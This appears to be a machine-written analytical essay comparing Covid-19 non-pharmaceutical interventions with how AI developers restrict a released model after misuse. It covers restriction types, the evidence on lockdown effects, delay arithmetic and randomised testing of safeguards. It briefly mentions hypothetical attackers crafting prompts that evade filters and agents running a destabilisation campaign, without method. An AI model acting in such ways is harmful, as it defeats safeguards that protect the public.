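# Covid-19 restrictions as evidence for how AI developers should restrict a model after misuse

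## Background: restrictions in an epidemic and restrictions on an AI model

A non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) is a measure against an epidemic that uses no drug or vaccine, such as closing schools, limiting gatherings or ordering people to stay at home. Governments relied on NPIs against Covid-19 from early 2020, when no vaccine existed, and researchers have since studied the results at length. AI developers face a related decision when they learn that people are using one of their models to commit fraud or break into computers. They can ban the offenders, switch off a feature or withdraw the model from everyone, and they usually have to choose before they know how far the harm will spread. Any such limit on a released model is a deployment restriction. These decisions matter most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time.

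Epidemic restrictions have a long, well-measured record, and restrictions on AI models have only a short, patchy one, so AI developers may want to use the epidemic evidence. How much they can learn from it depends on how similar the underlying problems are.

### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people an infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The pace also depends on the generation time, which is the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. Most estimates for the original Covid-19 virus put the generation time at about five days and R, before anyone took precautions, at roughly 2 to 3.

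R and the generation time together determine the doubling time, which is how long the number of new infections takes to double. If the interval between one infection and the next is always the same, the doubling time is the generation time multiplied by ln 2 / ln R. With a generation time of five days, new infections double in a little over three days if R is 3, and in nineteen days if R is 1.2. A measure can therefore help a great deal without stopping the epidemic, although the epidemic recedes only if R is below 1.

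Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million catch the virus on day 0, that R is 2, and that each round of infection takes five days. Cases reach the official count ten days after infection. 1% of infected people die, twenty days after catching the virus. On day 20 the city brings in measures that cut R to 0.8.

| Day | New infections in that round | New cases in the official count | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
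| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 (measures begin) | 1,600 | 400 | 1 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 40 | 655 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 50 | 419 | 655 | 10 |

On the day of the first death, officials see 400 new cases, while the true figure is four times as high. Infections start falling immediately after day 20, but the official count keeps rising for ten more days and deaths for twenty, so measures that are working appear at first to have failed. Real delays vary from person to person and many infections are never counted, which makes the figures even harder to interpret.

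Growth also slows without any government action. People who have recovered are mostly immune for a time, so an infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the virus. If everyone mixes evenly, R is proportional to the share of the population still susceptible. An epidemic that starts with an R of 2 therefore stops growing once half the population is immune, and one that starts with an R of 3 stops growing at two thirds. In general, the immune share needed is 1 − 1/R, where R is the starting value. Many people also become more careful when they hear of deaths nearby. A fall in infections after a measure is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the measure caused it.

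### The range of NPIs

Governments combined NPIs in many different orders and strengths. Ranked roughly by how much ordinary activity they stop, from mild to severe, the main ones are:

- advice to wash hands, keep a distance and stay at home when ill
- masks, first as a recommendation and then as a rule in shops and on public transport
- testing, isolation of infected people, and tracing and quarantine of their contacts
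- travel bans and quarantine for arrivals
- limits on gatherings, from a ceiling of a thousand people down to a handful
- closure of schools and universities
- closure of restaurants, bars and gyms, and then of most businesses that sell nothing essential
- lockdown, a legally binding order to stay at home except for listed purposes, usually with most businesses closed

People often use "lockdown" for every restriction on the list. This makes arguments about the evidence hard to follow, because a country could close its schools and ban large events without confining anyone to their home. The ranking also doesn't show who bears the burden of each restriction. Isolation is harsh for the person isolated but affects few people. It is a targeted restriction, which applies only to the people or activities judged dangerous, whereas a lockdown is a blanket restriction, which applies to nearly everyone,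 infected or not.

### How a developer restricts a released model

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers reach these hosted models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can refuse it, slow it down or cut off the sender.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) turned these possibilities into a framework in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They worried that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will appear only later, when users find ways to get more out of a model. Their list of tools draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks. Their process comes from cybersecurity, where firms have long planned for break-ins in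 four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The pairing with NPIs in the right-hand column below is loose and is not theirs, because public health played no part in the design.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Nearest NPI |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only approved ones | Isolation; exemptions for essential workers |
| On frequency of use | Caps the number of prompts, users or connected applications | Limits on gatherings |
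| On capabilities or features | Filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text a model can handle at once, stops customers from training it further, limits how far it can act alone | Mask rules, under which an activity continues in a safer form |
| On kinds of use | Bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, cuts access to the web and other tools | Closure of particular kinds of business |
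| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers it off, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Lockdown |

A developer can combine these restrictions. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' prompts, and users respond by building autonomous agents that run continuously. Journalists then discover that some of the agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as energy and emergency services, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, and then lifts the limit. A government might similarly reimpose a cap on gatherings while exempting hospitals.

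In their other case, a company temporarily withdraws its model from all users. Someone leaks a rival's powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that get past the company's filters faster than engineers can repair them. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that attackers could hack into their accounts. It shuts the model down, uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, tests them and restores service. The choice between narrow and broad measures here depends on whether the developer can still tell dangerous users from harmless ones.

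Some restrictions can take effect automatically when a monitoring system crosses a threshold, which helps when failures unfold quickly. Others need a human decision, because thresholds miss some problems and a mistaken shutdown can do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues expected that withdrawing a model would break customers' applications, push customers towards competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They noted that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. They feared that companies would hesitate more once their models were built into other firms' products. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a frontier model with paying customers, is a far harder case than the withdrawal of Tay.

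Developers have since built many of these tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its own in a report on its safeguards. They include access controls, monitoring of past conversations, threat intelligence, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and a rapid-response programme for new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). They also include real-time safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge dangerous. Most of these measures run all the time and are tightened only in an emergency, so they are more like a standing testing programme than a lockdown.

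O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from this approach. Anyone can download and run these models' parameters, and developers cannot enforce restrictions on copies they do not hold. Even when a developer hosts the model, it may know its paying customer but not the people who use that customer's app.

### Who has compared the two, and why

Early comparisons between Covid-19 and AI were about whether institutions would act at all. The best-known is *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written in 2020 by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. "Takeoff" is the transition from today's AI to systems that transform the economy. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Optimists expect a slow takeoff to be safer because society can learn from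 experience, heed warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna replied that institutions had all of these advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China but mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment, and people were still comparing the virus to flu in March 2020. She called her argument fairly speculative.

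Readers questioned the comparison. One observed that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a technology that matures over years. The same reader argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, aims to keep dangerous systems from arising, so it should be compared with preventing pandemics, not containing them. Another thought the virus resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one because it had appeared suddenly. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 matched a takeoff lasting months, and only the general lack of readiness before 2020 matched a slow one.

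These objections are weaker against a comparison with misuse, because a developer that restricts a released model is already past the stage of prevention and may have days rather than years to act. But Krakovna's evidence is about whether governments heed warnings, not how much a measure achieves once it is imposed. She came a little closer to that question in a later comment, which criticised Britain for delaying a lockdown against the Alpha variant for political reasons, and Britain and Canada for imposing travel bans against Omicron after it was already spreading at home. She also thought that governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on threats that resemble earlier ones.

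A few researchers have worked on both problems. Mrinank Sharma built statistical models of how non-pharmaceutical interventions affected transmission early in a doctorate, and later worked on safety classifiers and rapid responses to jailbreaks. Jan Kulveit left alignment research for a year to work on the pandemic, partly because the results of an intervention were visible within weeks or months, whereas work on AI risk may never get such a test. Kulveit expects lessons to transfer where a crisis unfolds over weeks or years rather than hours, the risk is at least partly visible, governments have some role, and the general population takes part. Misuse of a hosted model meets these conditions only in part. It is partly visible, but a single company can cut access without asking the public to change its behaviour, as health ministries had to.

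In 2026 two groups used epidemiology for a different purpose, to measure harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) and Abraham, Chen and colleagues' *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) both start from the problem that a rising count of AI incidents may reflect more reporting, more use or more harm per use. Health agencies handled unreliable case counts during Covid-19 by judging which phase an outbreak was in, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues apply this approach to AI. They define six phases for a type of AI incident, from no recorded occurrence through rapid expansion to a state in which incidents are rare and safeguards hold. A type can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. They found that statistical models could not determine the phase alone and that experts had to decide.

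In their case study of self-driving cars, the mean reporting delay was 170 days across 75 incidents taken from a public database built largely on press reports. That is many times longer than the delay for a Covid-19 case, so outsiders who rely on public databases face longer delays than health ministries did in 2020. A developer watching its own logs should learn of misuse much sooner, provided the harm leaves a trace there.

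Opponents of AI restrictions use the pandemic to make the opposite point from Krakovna's. Gary Bauer, in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), grants that the virus was serious and that AI has dangers, but accuses Democrats of using the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy before one election and of stirring up fear of AI before another. Republican governors also issued stay-at-home orders, in states such as Ohio and Florida, which weakens his claim about motive. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues more generally for relying on existing law, with modifications. He objects to treating AI as one technology because he sees it as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. Both men are writing about public policy, not about a company limiting its own product, but Lind's objection also supports targeted restrictions by a company. Both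 headlines reflect a reasonable worry that a measure adopted in alarm can do more harm than it prevents, though it would take measurement to establish whether particular NPIs did.

### When the evidence carries over

Analogies of this kind are common in AI policy, and some authors have tried to make them more rigorous. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not with epidemics. It lists similarities and differences for each, including how dangerous the technology was, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it depended on physical assets that someone could control. Vermeer concludes that no analogue fits AI as a whole, but each fits some possible forms of it. He treats encryption mainly as a warning, because US restrictions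 on distributing encryption software failed to stop its spread, and he expects similar trouble with open-source AI models.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and came to a more favorable view of analogies. Hatz concluded that an analogy can supply concepts and warnings even when the two fields differ a good deal, and that it is useful to learn that a policy that worked in one field would fail in the other. That seems right for Covid-19 too, but only if whoever makes the comparison states in advance what would keep a finding from transferring. Five conditions matter most for restrictions on a misused model.

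1. The harm feeds its own growth. Each infection can cause more infections. A jailbreak that users copy and pass on may behave similarly, whereas a lone fraudster who keeps a method secret does steady damage that does not multiply.

2. Delay is costly. Self-feeding growth usually makes it so, but a harm can also be urgent without spreading, as when one user is close to finishing a weapon. In that case the formula for the cost of delay in an epidemic gives no guidance, even though speed matters more than ever.

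3. The restriction reduces the harm. People who stay at home meet fewer others, and the virus has no other way to reach them. A banned user may open a new account or turn to an open-weight model. If this displacement, a shift of the restricted activity to another place, product or model, is complete, the developer has only moved the harm.

4. Legitimate users bear a cost. Without one, a developer could restrict at the first suspicion and leave the restriction in place for good, and there would be nothing to learn from the arguments over school closures. With a widely used model the cost is plain: safeguards block harmless requests, and a shutdown stops everyone's work.

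5. The time gained can be used for something better. NPIs in 2020 bought time for hospitals to prepare and for scientists to develop vaccines, so an infection postponed by a year was often a death prevented. A developer can use a pause to retrain a classifier or to warn the people under attack so that they can repair their systems. If it has no such repair in view, the same misuse is likely to resume on the day the restriction ends.

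## How well the effect of the Covid-19 restrictions is known

People disagree about how many Covid-19 deaths governments prevented by ordering people to stay at home, though nobody in the dispute denies that people who stay at home infect fewer others. For Europe in the spring of 2020, one widely quoted estimate is about 6,000 deaths prevented and another is about 3.1 million. Each depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure, or with the measure at another date. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, and much of the gap between the two figures comes from how they estimated it.

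### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments imposed several measures close together. If a country closes its schools on a Monday and orders people to stay at home on the Thursday, and R falls from 3 to 0.9, closing schools may have halved R and the order cut it by a further 40%, or the order may have caused the whole fall. Deaths follow weeks later, spread over many days, so the data fit both explanations about equally well. Telling them apart requires data from a country that took one step without the other.

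Governments also restricted most where the epidemic was worst. If a strict order always cuts deaths by 20%, a region heading for 500 deaths that adopts it will have 400, while a region heading for 100 that does nothing will have 100. Comparing the two would show four times as many deaths under the stricter policy, even though the order prevented 100. This problem is called reverse causation, because deaths affect the policy as well as the policy affecting deaths. The economists Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf ran a simple regression on about 30,000 observations, controlling for income, age, diabetes, hospital beds and recent deaths, and found that stricter policy was still associated with more deaths.

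The third difficulty is that people cut their contacts before they were ordered to. Suppose R starts at 3, frightened people cut their contacts until it is 1.2, and an order then lowers it to 0.8. A researcher who assumes that R would otherwise have stayed at 3 credits the order with a 73% cut, when the true figure is a third. A cut of a third still matters, because with five days between rounds of infection, new infections triple in a month at an R of 1.2 and fall by about three quarters at 0.8. But without an order, people who saw infections triple would probably have become more careful still, so even this comparison may overstate the order's effect.

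Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, modelled the feedback between perceived risk and each society's response in more than 100 countries. Deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold over the first two years, although most countries used similar measures. Strictness, national income and age explained only a small part of the variation. Lim and colleagues examined whether differences in how strongly societies responded to perceived risk could explain the rest.

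Later in the pandemic, immunity, new variants and the seasons made the effect of restrictions even harder to measure. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) cite all three in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, where they estimate the effect of whole sets of measures over time.

### Working backwards from deaths

The 3.1 million figure comes from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), by a team based mainly at Imperial College London. Testing missed most infections that spring, so the team started from deaths in 11 countries. They inferred the path of R that best accounted for those deaths, using existing estimates of the share of infected people who die, the time from infection to death, and the time between one person's infection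 and the infections that person causes. They allowed R to change only on days when a government introduced a measure. They also assumed that each measure had the same relative effect in every country, except that the effect of the last measure a country introduced could vary somewhat.

On average R started at 3.8 and stood at 0.66 by 4 May 2020, a fall of 82%. Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81% reduction to lockdown, with a range of 75% to 87%. They could not separate the effects of the other measures, because all the measures had begun between 2 and 29 March. They calculated that 3.1 million more people would have died if R had stayed at its starting value. According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had opened Flaxman and colleagues' paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

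The fall in R itself is well established. French researchers using hospital records estimated R at 0.67, compared with Flaxman and colleagues' 0.68, and Germany's public health institute estimated 0.76, compared with their 0.71. A large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their estimate of how many people had caught the virus.

The attribution to lockdown is much less certain. If people began avoiding each other a week before an order, the model could place the resulting drop in R only on the date of some measure. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, so their scenario without interventions overstates deaths. They added that the scenario also leaves out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, which understates deaths. The 3.1 million is best read as a rough, probably high estimate of the deaths that governments and frightened citizens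 prevented together.

Sweden illustrates the difficulty, because it was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown and R fell below 1 there too. In the fitted model, the Swedish ban on public events cut R by 71%, while the same kind of ban cut it by less than 2% in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that the ban affected Swedes' behaviour so much more. More likely, the model attributes nearly all of the fall in R to the last measure introduced, which was the events ban in Sweden and usually a lockdown elsewhere. Even which measure came last is a judgement call, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. If the modeller uses the earlier date, another measure becomes the last one and the model attributes the fall to that measure instead.

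In a commentary on the same paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) made a different objection, that R falls even without restrictions as people become immune. Immunity does lower R, but its effect was small at this stage. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that between 3.2% and 4.0% of people had caught the virus by 4 May. If people mixed evenly, that much immunity would lower an R of 3.8 only to about 3.7. Fear of the virus is a far more serious rival explanation for the fall in R.

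Evidence from a wider set of countries gives some support to the view that the orders reduced transmission. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring* tracked R in 170 countries and found that in most of them it dropped below 1 in early 2020 only after major NPIs had begun. But people became alarmed within weeks of the orders, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. Lifting the measures had more varied effects on R, which would be surprising if the orders alone had been keeping it down.

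### Comparing one place with another

Researchers who distrust modelled counterfactuals can compare places that adopted different policies. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed an early study of this kind in his blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021). Eran Bendavid of Stanford University and colleagues compared eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had no compulsory stay-at-home orders or business closures. Growth in cases slowed significantly after non-pharmaceutical interventions were introduced in nine of the ten countries, but the researchers found no clear additional benefit from the stricter measures in any country. With only two comparison countries, this finding depends heavily on whether Sweden and South Korea resembled the other eight.

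*The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality* (Mader and Rüttenauer, 2022) has a much wider scope, covering 169 countries from July 2020 to September 2021. Mader and Rüttenauer chose this later period because governments were by then acting at different times, which makes the effects easier to separate. They used a form of synthetic control. In this method, researchers take a country that adopts a measure and combine data from countries that haven't into a comparison whose deaths track that country's before the measure. They treat any later gap between the two as the effect.

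None of the ten non-pharmaceutical interventions examined had a substantial and consistent effect on deaths. The trend in deaths changed slightly about thirty days after strict stay-at-home rules, and less so after workplace closures, but neither change was statistically significant. A test of the same method on vaccination, to check that it could detect an effect, showed a clear one of about 90 fewer deaths a day in a country of 60 million, starting 45 days after the country had given 80 doses per 100 people.

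That check is reassuring, but Mader and Rüttenauer point out a remaining weakness. Suppose a country with 10 deaths a day is heading for 40, imposes a measure, and stays at 10. If its double also stays at 10, because the countries in it never faced a surge, the estimated effect is zero, although the measure prevented 30 deaths a day. They could not test for this with their data. They also counted a measure as present only at its strictest level, so their main results show the effect of moving to that level, often from a milder version of the same rule.

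Synthetic control studies have given very different answers for Sweden's first wave. In *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, the Danish economist Jonas Herby (2026) reviewed five of them. One estimated that a lockdown would have prevented 38% of deaths, and another around 40%. Four of the five matched Sweden to its synthetic control using 13 to 25 days of data. Herby thinks the results reflect where the virus happened to arrive first. The regions around Stockholm had their winter school holiday in the ninth week of the year, when skiers were catching the virus in the Alps. He split Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week, all with the same policy, and repeated the analysis. Only the week-nine regions differed greatly from their synthetic control, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

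Herby's test doesn't fully support his inference. A lockdown can prevent the most deaths where the virus is already widespread, so an effective one could produce the same pattern, and he concedes that a lockdown might have helped Stockholm. His argument about delay is harder to rebut. People who die of Covid-19 do so on average 26 days after infection, and few die within the first two weeks. He cites a study which found that closing schools cut deaths by 75% after ten days, but a difference that early must have another cause.

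Simpler comparisons are also hard to interpret because the virus reached places at different times. *Epidemiological waves* (Harvey, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that countries that acted early had fewer waves and fewer deaths in them. But it measured time from a country's tenth death, and people in countries that reached that point late had already seen Italy's hospitals fill, so they were probably careful early too. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, compares American states and finds that before vaccines arrived, Democratic-leaning states had no clear advantage in Covid-19 deaths despite keeping restrictions for longer. But the virus struck New York and its neighbours before anyone had much warning, so this comparison is a weak test of what the restrictions did.

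When results depend so much on method, one response is to try many methods. Patel and Bendavid, in *100,000 models show that not much was learned*, describe a study they published in *Science Advances* in 2024. They combined 16 kinds of government response, 181 countries and four outcomes (cases, infections, Covid-19 deaths and deaths from all causes above the normal level) into 99,736 statistical models. In 42% of the models, outcomes improved after stricter responses. No subset of the models, such as those that counted only cases, clearly showed better or worse outcomes.

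The exercise is a good reason not to treat any single model as decisive. But 42% is not the probability that restrictions worked. If most of the models share a flaw, such as reverse causation, running thousands of them does not correct it. The result shows that data of this kind can establish little about the restrictions, not that the restrictions had no effect.

### Pooling the studies

The best-known sceptical figures come from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2022) reported that lockdowns in Europe and the United States reduced Covid-19 deaths by 0.2% on average. The journal version, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (2024), raised that estimate to 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths prevented in Europe and 4,000 in the United States in the spring of 2020. A second calculation,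 which adds up the effects of individual measures, gave 10.7%. The estimate for stay-at-home orders alone was 2.0%.

The three economists call any compulsory NPI a lockdown, even a mask rule. Their 3.2% is an estimate of what compulsion added, because it compares Europe's average strictness, 76 on an index that runs to 100, with 44, the score for a government that only issues recommendations. Herby and colleagues accept that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to make people careful in the first place, and that the mildest restrictions may have worked about as well as strict ones.

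They often had to extrapolate linearly to get a percentage. In one study, each extra point of strictness was associated with 0.2 fewer deaths per million people. Multiplying this by the 32 points between 44 and 76 and by Europe's population gives about 4,800 fewer deaths, or 2.8% of the total recorded by the end of that study. But epidemics aren't linear, because the same cut in R saves many more lives where the virus is spreading fast than where it is rare.

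The 3.2% figure also depends on how the studies were weighted. It is an average of eight studies, whose results range from 35.3% fewer deaths to 11.7% more. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller standard errors, so three studies, with effects of 4.0%, 2.4% and 0.3%, make up about three quarters of the total weight. The unweighted average is 8.9%. Dropping the one study that found more deaths would raise the weighted average to about 4.8%. A small standard error means that an estimate is precise given the study's own model, but it is not evidence that the model accounts for reverse causation. Still, Herby and colleagues can fairly reply that none of these choices brings the estimate close to 3.1 million deaths prevented. Even the study that found a 35.3% reduction implies only about 103,000 deaths prevented in Europe.

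Nicolas Banholzer, who had estimated the effects of NPIs himself, criticised the first version with two colleagues. In a letter that Gelman published in *3 examples of post-publication review* (2022), he objected to the vague definition of lockdown and to estimating the effects of single measures when their combined effect was what mattered. He also objected to excluding every study that used an outcome other than deaths or lacked a particular kind of comparison group, which ruled out the study by Flaxman and colleagues. Gelman agreed. Cochrane Austria, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, likewise remarked that the selection criteria focused more on which studies to exclude than on which to include. Banholzer's most damaging point was that most of the studies used the same data from the same places and months and differed mainly in method. Their errors are therefore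 not independent, so pooling the studies in a meta-analysis does not cancel them.

The economists responded in *A Reply to “Comment on ‘A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis’”* (2023). They argued that their definition makes no difference to a result about the average level of restriction. They used deaths because testing varied too much for case counts to be comparable, and including hospital admissions would have added only one or two studies. They left out models like Flaxman's because those models can't separate the effect of government orders from that of voluntary caution. That last reason is sound, but excluding one side's evidence doesn't make the remaining evidence any better.

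They are less convincing on reverse causation. They say that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that none of 37 European countries had more than one recorded death per million when its measures became strict. But deaths trail infections by weeks, and a government can react to rising cases and hospital admissions before deaths rise. One of their eight studies suggests that the bias is real. In that study, stricter policy was associated with many more deaths up to two weeks later, but with fewer deaths three weeks later.

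### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree on more than is apparent from their headlines. Herby and colleagues say that physical distancing works, and even the critics who disputed the Swedish result accept that non-pharmaceutical interventions as a whole slowed the virus. Flaxman and colleagues accept that people would have changed their behaviour even without restrictions.

Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded in a 2023 review that NPIs can bring "powerful, effective and prolonged reductions in viral transmission". Herby objects that the review assessed society's whole response rather than compulsory orders alone. Both positions can be right, because a country where caution and mild rules have already brought R close to 1 gains much less from a stay-at-home order than one where R is still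 2.

Researchers disagree about how much stay-at-home orders in particular helped, and neither extreme has good support. The claim that the orders accounted for nearly all of the restrictions' effect depends on a model that attributes the effect to whichever measure came last, and the comparisons used to argue that they did almost nothing can hide a benefit because of reverse causation.

The estimated effect also depends on whether a study measures infections or deaths. Mader and Rüttenauer found that workplace closures, public transport closures and contact tracing reduced cases, but found no significant effect on deaths. They suggest that age may explain the difference, because a measure that mainly protects people of working age prevents many infections but few deaths. A finding from 2021, when people were already cautious and increasingly vaccinated, is also weak evidence of what a measure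 did in March 2020, when hardly anyone was either. There is fairly strong evidence that the combined response of spring 2020 prevented a great many deaths, but only weak evidence of how many any particular order prevented.

### What a developer can measure

A developer that restricts a hosted model can avoid much of this because it can choose at random which accounts to restrict, which no government did with its lockdown. For example, it can switch on a new safety classifier for a random half of accounts. Users in both halves hear the same news and come across the same jailbreaks, so comparing the halves cancels out changes in behaviour that would have happened anyway. Random choice also rules out reverse causation, because users' behaviour has no influence on which accounts are restricted. The developer can also separate the effects of measures introduced together. If it caps prompts for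 a separately drawn random half, it gets four groups, which show what each measure does alone and what they do together. It can count false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, in the same way.

A developer can also run a classifier over last month's logged traffic to see which prompts it would have blocked. This is quick and puts nobody at risk, but it assumes that users won't adapt to the classifier. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 known fraudulent prompts in the logs may catch 40 of the next 100, because fraudsters rephrase. Flaxman and colleagues' scenario had a similar flaw, because it assumed that people would not adapt to the absence of a measure.

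Random trials also have limits. Serious misuse is so rare that even a large trial may not show clearly whether a safeguard works. If one account in 100,000 is dangerous, a service with ten million accounts has 100 of them, or about 50 in each half of a trial. A safeguard that stops 30% of offenders would leave 35 in one half and 50 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. For the gravest dangers, such as help with a weapon, a developer could hardly justify leaving half its users without the safeguard to get a clearer estimate. If it restricts everyone or withdraws the model, it can only compare misuse before and after the change, as the health ministries did with infections.

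Users can also move between the two halves of the trial. Suppose that all 50 offenders in the protected half open new accounts and end up in the unprotected half. The trial would then show no misuse with the safeguard and 100 cases without it, so the safeguard would seem to work perfectly even though the total hadn't changed. Assigning whole organisations, or all accounts that share a payment method, to the same half would reduce this movement but not eliminate it.

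Undetected misuse is a harder problem, much like the problem with Covid-19 case counts. If there are 100 cases of misuse a month, a developer might detect 30. It then restricts the model and improves its monitoring at the same time. Cases fall to 60, but the developer now detects 36 of them, so the recorded number rises. Epidemiologists could use deaths, which officials recorded more reliably than infections. A developer has no such count, only reports from victims, banks and security firms, which arrive late and cover part of the harm. As in an antibody survey, it can review a random sample of conversations with the same method before and after a change, but rare misuse would require an enormous sample. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs.

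A developer cannot see harm that happens outside its service. Its logs show the same drop in traffic whether a fraudster gives up or moves to an open-weight model.

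## Timing: what a delay of days costs

A restriction's effect depends on when it starts as well as how strong it is. New infections in a growing epidemic rise by a roughly constant percentage each day, so each day of delay adds more infections than the day before. The effect of a delay is easy to calculate in theory, but it is much harder to say how many lives an earlier start would have saved, and researchers still disagree about England in March 2020.

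### The arithmetic of delay

If daily new infections double every d days, delaying a measure by t days multiplies the number of daily new infections at its start by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a one-week delay means the measure starts with four times as many new infections a day, and a two-week delay means sixteen times as many. With a doubling time of 14 days, a one-week delay adds only about 40%.

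The total number of infections in the wave changes in almost the same proportion. In the earlier example of an imaginary city, measures cut R from 2 to 0.8 starting on day 20, and about 9,500 people catch the virus before the wave dies out. If the measures start on day 15 instead, about 4,700 do. At a fatality rate of 1%, the five-day delay leads to about 48 more deaths.

A late start also means longer restrictions. With R at 0.8, new infections take about fifteen days to halve, so the city that waits five extra days needs about fifteen more days of restrictions to get back to the same level.

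The formula assumes that growth stays steady during the delay, that the measure works equally well on either date, and that R stays below 1 until the wave is over. Models that make similar assumptions give similar answers. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a German model in which moving social distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold. In a Chinese model from the same review, acting five days early led to 40,991 cases by the end of April and acting five days late led to 351,874. Both results imply a doubling time of a little over three days.

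### American cities in 1918

American cities closed schools, churches and theatres against influenza in the autumn of 1918, some much sooner than others. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, collected the dates of 19 kinds of non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) in 17 cities. Cities that introduced several of them early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that did not, according to the results quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). Their total excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

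*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, published a few months later by Markel, Lipman and colleagues, covered 43 cities over 24 weeks, using newspapers, health department records and weekly death counts. It counted each city's response time as the days from when deaths from influenza and pneumonia began to accelerate to the city's first major measure. In the worst week of the first peak, the typical city in the faster half had 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 126 in the slower half. Over the whole period the figures were 451 and 580, which is 22% lower in the faster half. The two studies agree closely, though they cover many of the same cities.

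The difference in total deaths is much smaller than the formula predicts. The typical fast city acted about nine days sooner than the typical slow one. Even if influenza deaths had doubled only once a week, a nine-day delay should have more than doubled the toll, but the slower cities had just 29% more deaths. The most likely reason is that the measures didn't last, so early action spread deaths out more than it prevented them. School closures and bans on gatherings were in force together for a median of four weeks, no vaccine followed, and in many cities deaths rose again once restrictions ended.

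The fast cities also tended to have more warning, because the epidemic struck the East first and reached cities further west later. Only three of the 21 fastest cities were in the East, compared with 13 of the 18 that took more than a week. Markel and colleagues found no sign that population size, density, age or sex explained the differences in deaths, but none of these measures how much warning a city had.

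Comparing cities within one region removes part of this problem, and cities that acted sooner still tended to have lower death rates. Of the seven western cities, Denver took nine days to act and San Francisco eleven, and they lost 631 and 673 people per 100,000. The other five acted within five days and lost between 414 and 506. Minneapolis acted after six days and lost 267, while neighbouring St Paul waited 35 days and lost 413. But these comparisons cover only nine cities, and Grand Rapids, which took 17 days, had the lowest death rate of all 43.

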